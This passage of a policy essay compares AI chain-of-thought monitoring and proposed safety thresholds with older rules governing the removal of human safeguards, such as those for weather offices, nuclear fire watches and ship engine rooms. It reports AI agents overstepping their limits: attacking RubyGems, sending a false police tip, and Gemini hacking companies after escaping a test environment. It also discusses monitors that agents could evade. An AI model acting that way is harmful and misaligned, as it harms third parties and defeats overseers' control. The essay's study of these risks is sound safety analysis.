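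On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed a shared set of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before proceeding, and that the first check would cover monitoring. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be sufficient to pass it.

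OpenAI suggests perplexity as one of the measures for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. A perplexity threshold would therefore catch one cause of the loss of monitorability, but it could miss others, since Wang and colleagues found that design changes and later training also matter. OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other tests.

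### The critics' case

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinise their models. If they are right, the problem with Astra is more specific than the lack of a future tool. OpenAI had a safeguard that worked reasonably well, weakened it with a new product, and had nothing equally valuable to replace it.

The people exposed to the risk often had no say in it. O'Keefe and Winter list several incidents from 2026 besides the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies after it broke out of a test environment. A developer that bears only a small part of the harm, like the hypothetical railway, has too little reason to wait.

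Several of these incidents happened during testing, before the models' release, which weakens the case that holding back a release is cautious enough. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. A promise to wait for a safeguard therefore does little unless it also covers training and internal use.

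In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) accepts that companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer. But she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace, so nobody can be confident that containment is working. This is a serious point because OpenAI relies on monitors to trigger its halts.

The critics have a stronger case about monitoring than about stopping development altogether. They can cite a measured decline in a safeguard that companies say they depend on. It is much less certain how much harm a longer pause would prevent, or how much it would hurt people who would benefit from the models in the meantime. A developer could respond to much of the criticism by continuing development but refusing to release a model that is harder to monitor than the last one.

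### How far the railway comparison holds

Unlike in the railway cases, AI developers have often released models without removing any human safeguard. Before interpretability research, no inspector read a model's internal activity, so there was no such inspector to remove. Companies have replaced many human reviewers of posts, products and code, but that decision is separate from releasing a model. Counting every release as an early removal would overstate how common such removals are and make the important cases harder to identify.

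Some releases do resemble the removal of a safeguard, though. When a new model's written reasoning becomes less informative, people lose something they were using to catch dangerous errors. The closest precedent is the Therac-25, in which software replaced hardware circuits. Like the Therac-25, Astra falls outside the six classes because the safeguard that weakened was not a person.

Human oversight may also be disappearing inside the companies without any formal decision. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models, so the monitor and the agent may share weaknesses. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and check, among other things, that monitors cover every internal use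 and would notice an agent working against them. A pilot with OpenAI has begun. The Hugging Face incident shows why evaluators should check coverage first.

A second difference is that the AI being overseen keeps changing. Positive train control was finished five years late, but the trains it had to stop in 2020 obeyed the same physics as those in 2008, and the law listed the accidents it had to prevent. Interpretability has neither advantage. In 2025, Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to inspect their models because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A monitor that passes its tests on one model may do worse on the next, so the comparison that establishes equal safety, the fifth stage of readiness, must be repeated for each new model.

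This makes delay more harmful than it was on the railways, where a late safeguard meant that the same risk continued for longer. If an AI safeguard is late, the model it was built for may no longer be in use, and the work may have to start again on a more capable one.

Partial coverage is a problem for AI, as it was at Ladbroke Grove. Anthropic's monitors cannot stop an agent that belongs to a developer with no monitors.

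Equal safety is the hardest part of the aviation comparison to apply to AI. Aviation regulators can ask whether one pilot is as safe as two, and count accidents per flight. It is not obvious whether a new AI model should be compared with the previous model, the people who would otherwise do the work, or no model at all. AI companies also measure monitorability in different ways. Davies and Bearman identified five indicators that the companies should publish, including how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor and how much the written reasoning helps to catch it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of the five, but none has published them all.

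The previous model is probably the most practical baseline. A developer could run the same monitor and planted misbehaviour on both models and compare how much the monitor misses. By that standard, Astra's written reasoning was a step backwards on OpenAI's own account, and the company would have had to show that other safeguards made up the difference before releasing it. Regulators of older industries would recognise the test's weakness, which is that if the previous model was unsafe, a new one can pass by being no worse.

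## Rules that tie removal to proof

Canada, unlike the United States, made rear braking a condition of removing the caboose. Legislators and regulators have also tried to control whether other industries remove people before their technical replacements work. These rules differ mainly in what the employer must show, who judges the evidence, and whether anyone must bring the people back if the technology fails.

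### Certification before closure

In the early 1990s the U.S. National Weather Service was replacing its radars, automating weather observations and planning to close many local offices. The *Weather Service Modernization Act* (1992) let the service install the new equipment, but the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees it, could not close, merge, automate or move an office without first certifying that this would cause no "degradation of service". The Act defined automating as replacing employees with equipment, so the requirement also applied to replacing observers at offices that stayed open.

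Certification took several steps.

1. The National Research Council, an independent scientific body, reviewed the criteria, including the statistics needed to show that service would not get worse.
2. The service tested the modernised system at several stations working together over a sustained period.
3. For each office, the Secretary compared the old and new services in detail and identified any area the new radars would not cover at 10,000 feet.
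4. A committee of 12 could review the proposal. Five members came from government agencies, and the other seven from groups such as emergency planners, pilots, farmers and the employees' union.
5. The public had 60 days to comment.
6. The Secretary published the final decision and sent it to Congress.

Similarly, the service could not dismantle an old radar until it had documented that the replacement worked reliably and had enough trained staff and maintenance support. After an office closed, someone had to stay in the area for at least two years as a contact for pilots, emergency planners and other users.

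This process was slow. The Act banned closures before 1996 whatever the evidence showed. The National Research Council endorsed the proposed criteria in a July 1993 report, with reservations about some of those for automated observing equipment, according to National Weather Service (1994). The Act called for final criteria within a year, but the service did not propose the ones specific to closing an office until June 1996, and it was still answering comments on them that October (National Weather Service, 1996). The government sent Congress the certifications for closing 52 offices on November 30, 1998, about six years after the Act (National Weather Service, 1998). The rule did not cause all of that delay, since the service also had to install and test the equipment.

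The Act required proof before closure, whereas the FAA had cut specialists at its flight service stations before it had such proof. The Act also had a political purpose. Its implementing regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) was meant to "promote confidence that public safety is being adequately considered".

The Act had some weak points. The Secretary who wanted to close an office also certified that closing it would be harmless. A significant staff cut that involved no automation needed only advance notice, so an office could lose many of its people and still count as open. The certificate was a prediction, and the Act did not require anyone to compare the service before and after a closure, or to reopen an office if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

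### Fire watches

In American nuclear plants, people often stand in for equipment that has failed. A fire watch, for example, is a worker who patrols or guards an area where the normal fire protection is not working. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats fire watches as a temporary measure until the plant makes repairs.

The best-known case involved Thermo-Lag, a fire barrier that many plants had wrapped around electrical cables. One version was supposed to protect the cables for one hour and another for three, but according to the NRC, neither did so consistently in tests in 1992. The agency asked plants to take compensatory measures and plan a permanent solution. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the NRC then spent six years making agreements with plant operators. NRC (1996) describes petitions that the agency was still handling four years after the tests,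 including a request to suspend the licence of a reactor in Texas.

A fire watch helps people start fighting a fire sooner, but it doesn't protect the cables as a barrier does. If a worker passes through a room once an hour, a fire that starts at a random moment will burn for half an hour on average before the worker sees it, and for almost an hour at worst. A sound one-hour barrier would protect the cables during that time, but a defective one might not. The NRC has acknowledged that the standard measures may not be enough in some plants, and it suggests alternatives ranging from better procedures to newer fire protection technology.

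Temporary measures also tend to stay in place. In 2008 GAO listed the use of fire watches and similar measures "for extended periods" among the NRC's long-standing unresolved issues. GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the NRC had not implemented GAO's recommendation on these measures, although it had taken some other action.

Money is one likely reason. Let R be the cost of the repair, r the yearly cost of capital and w the yearly cost of the watch. Postponing the repair for a year saves rR and costs w, so the plant gains by waiting as long as

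w < rR.

A plant can save money by posting a watch instead of repairing a barrier. If the repair costs $20 million and capital costs 8 percent a year, each year of delay saves $1.6 million. Five people who take turns keeping watch, at $120,000 a year each, cost $600,000, so the plant is $1 million better off each year. A regulator can change this with a firm repair deadline or a charge that rises the longer the watch continues.

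### Shift technical advisers

During the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. The NRC then required plants to add a shift technical adviser, someone with engineering training who could help the operators diagnose unusual events. The agency intended the post to last only until plants had improved their control rooms and their senior operators' qualifications.

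That is the right order for replacing a human check, since the adviser stays until the improvements are in place. But it is hard to judge when a control room or an operator's training has become good enough, and the adviser's role lasted decades longer than planned. In 1985 the NRC let plants combine the job with that of a suitably qualified senior operator. This kept the engineering knowledge on shift, but a plant could lose an adviser whose only task was to stand back and think. Uber's test cars had a similar loss when one operator took over both jobs.

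### Reverse ALARP

Employers in Britain judge a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A reverse ALARP argument applies the same test to existing safeguards. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, gives the example of an operator who argues that restoring a failed safeguard, on an installation with only a short life left, would cost far more than it is worth.

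Suppose repairing a platform's fire pump would cost £8 million and prevent £1 million of expected harm before the platform closes. In its 2006 offshore principles, HSE treated a factor of six as the minimum for such calculations, so an operator might reasonably refuse to buy a new pump that cost eight times its benefit. But Oil & Gas UK's guidance does not let the operator use the same figures to justify leaving an existing pump broken. Because the pump was already installed, the guidance treats repairing it as good practice, which the operator has to follow whatever the calculation shows. It makes an exception if the reason for the safeguard has gone, for example because the hazard no longer exists.

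A replacement on order does not meet that exception, because the hazard is still there. A working replacement might be acceptable on other grounds. HSE's offshore principles allow a company to depart from good practice if it can make a robust case that its own measures are likely to be at least as safe. Together, these positions let an employer exchange one safeguard for another but rarely allow a period with neither in place.

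According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025), the guide for inspectors at the nuclear regulator ONR, the regulator does not generally accept a temporary increase in risk just because it is brief. It may accept that an old facility is not worth improving if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. Few delivery dates for new technology are that firm. Positive train control, for example, was five years late despite a deadline in federal law.

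The main weakness of the rule is that two otherwise identical plants may have different duties because one of them once installed an extra safeguard. A manager who knows this may be reluctant to try out an additional inspector, for fear of never being allowed to stop. Regulators could reduce that problem by agreeing at the start that the inspector is part of a trial. The fact that somebody once paid for a measure also doesn't show that it is good practice, since companies sometimes buy things they don't need. And ONR points out that good practice is a regulatory policy concept with no legal force of its own, so a court could take a different view.

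### Reviewing changes in staffing

Chemical companies use a procedure called management of change. Before altering a hazardous process, the company must write down what it is changing and why, how the change affects safety, how long it will last and who must approve it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required this of American plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals since it issued its process safety rule in 1992.

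OSHA's rule lists changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not staffing. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, drew attention to the omission. One person at the control board had been running three units. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not properly assessed how organisational changes could affect safety, and it recommended that OSHA require reviews of staffing changes. OSHA said in 2009 guidance that such changes can need a review if they affect process safety. The British offshore principles were already clearer, because HSE included changes in "people" alongside plant, substances and procedures.

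This kind of review makes someone think about what the departing worker did. It could have revealed that staff at the FAA's flight service stations were making weather observations nobody had formally requested. But the company usually reviews its own decision, and it only has to consider the effect on safety, which is much easier than showing that the new arrangement is as safe as the old one.

Reviewing changes one at a time can also hide their combined effect. If ten staffing cuts each raise the risk of an accident by 2 percent, any one of them may look negligible, but together they raise it by about 22 percent. HSE warns companies against dividing risks so finely that each part looks trivial. A company can guard against this by comparing each proposed staffing level with the level several years ago as well as last month's.

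### Bringing the person back

Ship engine rooms are a working example of a rule for restoring the human. Some ships had been running with fewer people since at least 1964, when a company automated the boiler of the Great Lakes steamer William G. Mather (Guild and Peter, 2020, *Machinery Space Automation and the History of Coast Guard Testing Requirements*). The U.S. Coast Guard at first relied on advisory circulars, then turned its policy into regulations in *Vital System Automation* (1988).

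Under the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, a ship that replaces engine-room staff with automation must be as safe as the same ship with full manual supervision of its machinery. Under the code's *Automated vessels* section, the ship's certificate requires enough crew to attend the engine room continuously until the system has proved reliable. The U.S. Coast Guard considers a smaller crew after a trial period, and may send an inspector to watch the ship under way before agreeing. If the equipment later proves unsafe or unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the Coast Guard changes the crew requirement to compensate.

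The regulations also preserve the controls a returning engineer would need. A ship with remote propulsion control must keep manual controls beside the engine that can override the remote ones. If the remote system fails, it must hold the engine's speed and direction until someone takes over, and alarms must sound on the bridge and in the machinery spaces. By contrast, when American railroads removed the caboose, they also lost its rear brake valve.

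The crew is restored only if a Coast Guard officer judges the equipment unreliable, and that judgement depends on good information about failures. Guild and Peter describe a renewed emphasis, since the loss of the cargo ship El Faro, on how the Coast Guard oversees tests of vital machinery. A ship cannot hire an engineer at sea, so in the short run the rule works only if people with the right skills are still aboard.

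Other rules leave less to judgement. Under the 2025 track inspection waiver, inspectors return to two visits a week if the machines find too many defects, and the Honda light jet needs a copilot whenever its autopilot is unavailable. All of these rules take effect after a fault or a poor result. There seems to be no working example of a rule that brings a person back because the replacement missed its delivery date.

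That may be because a regulator cautious enough to write such a rule would normally keep the person until the device was delivered. The rule would still be useful where a regulator has decided to allow an interim period without the person. Permission to operate that way could expire on the promised date unless the device was working by then. The employer would have to pay to keep enough trained people available to fill the job again, but an employer confident about the date would expect to pay for only a short time.

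### Objections to these rules

Rules that protect a human check can preserve jobs that no longer make sense. *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*, a 1990 National Research Council study, found that American crewing laws and licences still separated deck officers from engineers as automation was blurring the line between them. The national merchant marine academy offered training for both licences, but fewer and fewer students took it, largely because the system encouraged them to specialise. European and Japanese operators had pioneered most of the advances that allowed smaller crews.

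The safety record gave some support to the companies that wanted to cut crews further. According to MarineLink's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety*, the crew of a typical new American ship had fallen from about 45 to between 20 and 24 in 30 years, and accidents and injuries had also fallen over the last 20 of those years. The study, from the National Academies, found no causal link between crew size and safety. As with train crews, this does not show that the people removed had contributed nothing to safety, because ships and equipment were improving at the same time. According to the study, the safety of automation and smaller crews "should not be taken for granted".

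A law can protect what a person's work achieves without protecting the job itself. The weather Act protected the quality of forecasts, warnings and observations, and the engine-room rule protects the safety of the ship. Such a rule can still be too rigid. The weather Act defined degradation as any decrease in the quality or type of service, specifically including a loss of existing radar coverage at 10,000 feet. Read literally, that definition could disqualify a new radar that gave a whole county much better tornado warnings but lost coverage over one valley. A better test would allow some trade-offs while protecting people from any serious new danger.

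Some critics worry that requiring proof gives unions and other opponents a veto, but that depends on who makes the final decision. Under the weather Act, the union was represented on the committee and anyone could comment for 60 days, but neither the union nor the commenters could stop the Secretary. The ban on closures before 1996 was harder to justify, because it applied even to an office whose replacement was ready. A test that nobody can pass would also amount to a veto, and the railroads say the "as safe or safer" rule for train crews is such a test. A regulator can answer that objection by stating in advance what evidence would be enough.

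An employer can usually install safer technology while the person it will replace is still there, so these rules need not delay it. The weather service could bring its new radars into use before it closed any offices. A railway that has to keep a second driver for two extra years at $9 million a year spends an extra $18 million, but its passengers get the new device just as soon. But a company may need the money it would save on wages to pay for the device, or the person may be in danger, as caboose crews were in rear-end collisions. A regulator should then count that harm as a disadvantage of waiting. In its guidance on choosing between safety measures, ONR recommends considering whether a simple, quick measure could reduce the risk while a company prepares a more complete one.

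The objection that only real use can supply the evidence is harder to answer, but a trial with the crew still in place supplies some of it. The National Academies study proposed that the Coast Guard conditionally approve smaller crews, then check a staffing model's predictions with sea trials that log what the crew did. The most useful log entries would record each time someone had to step in.

If an automated engine room runs for 1,000 hours without needing help, the rule of three implies that its emergency rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a ship that operates for 6,000 hours a year would have 18 emergencies a year. A clean 1,000-hour record might justify letting the engineer sleep near an alarm, but not sending the engineer ashore.

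A trial with everyone present also cannot show how the remaining people will behave once the others are gone. They may become tired or complacent, or trust the machine too much. Withdrawing people in stages, as Utah does with its prescribing pilots, can reveal some of these problems while few people are at risk. It will not reveal a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 years of operation. For that risk, the regulator has to rely on engineering analysis and decide who should bear the burden of the remaining doubt.
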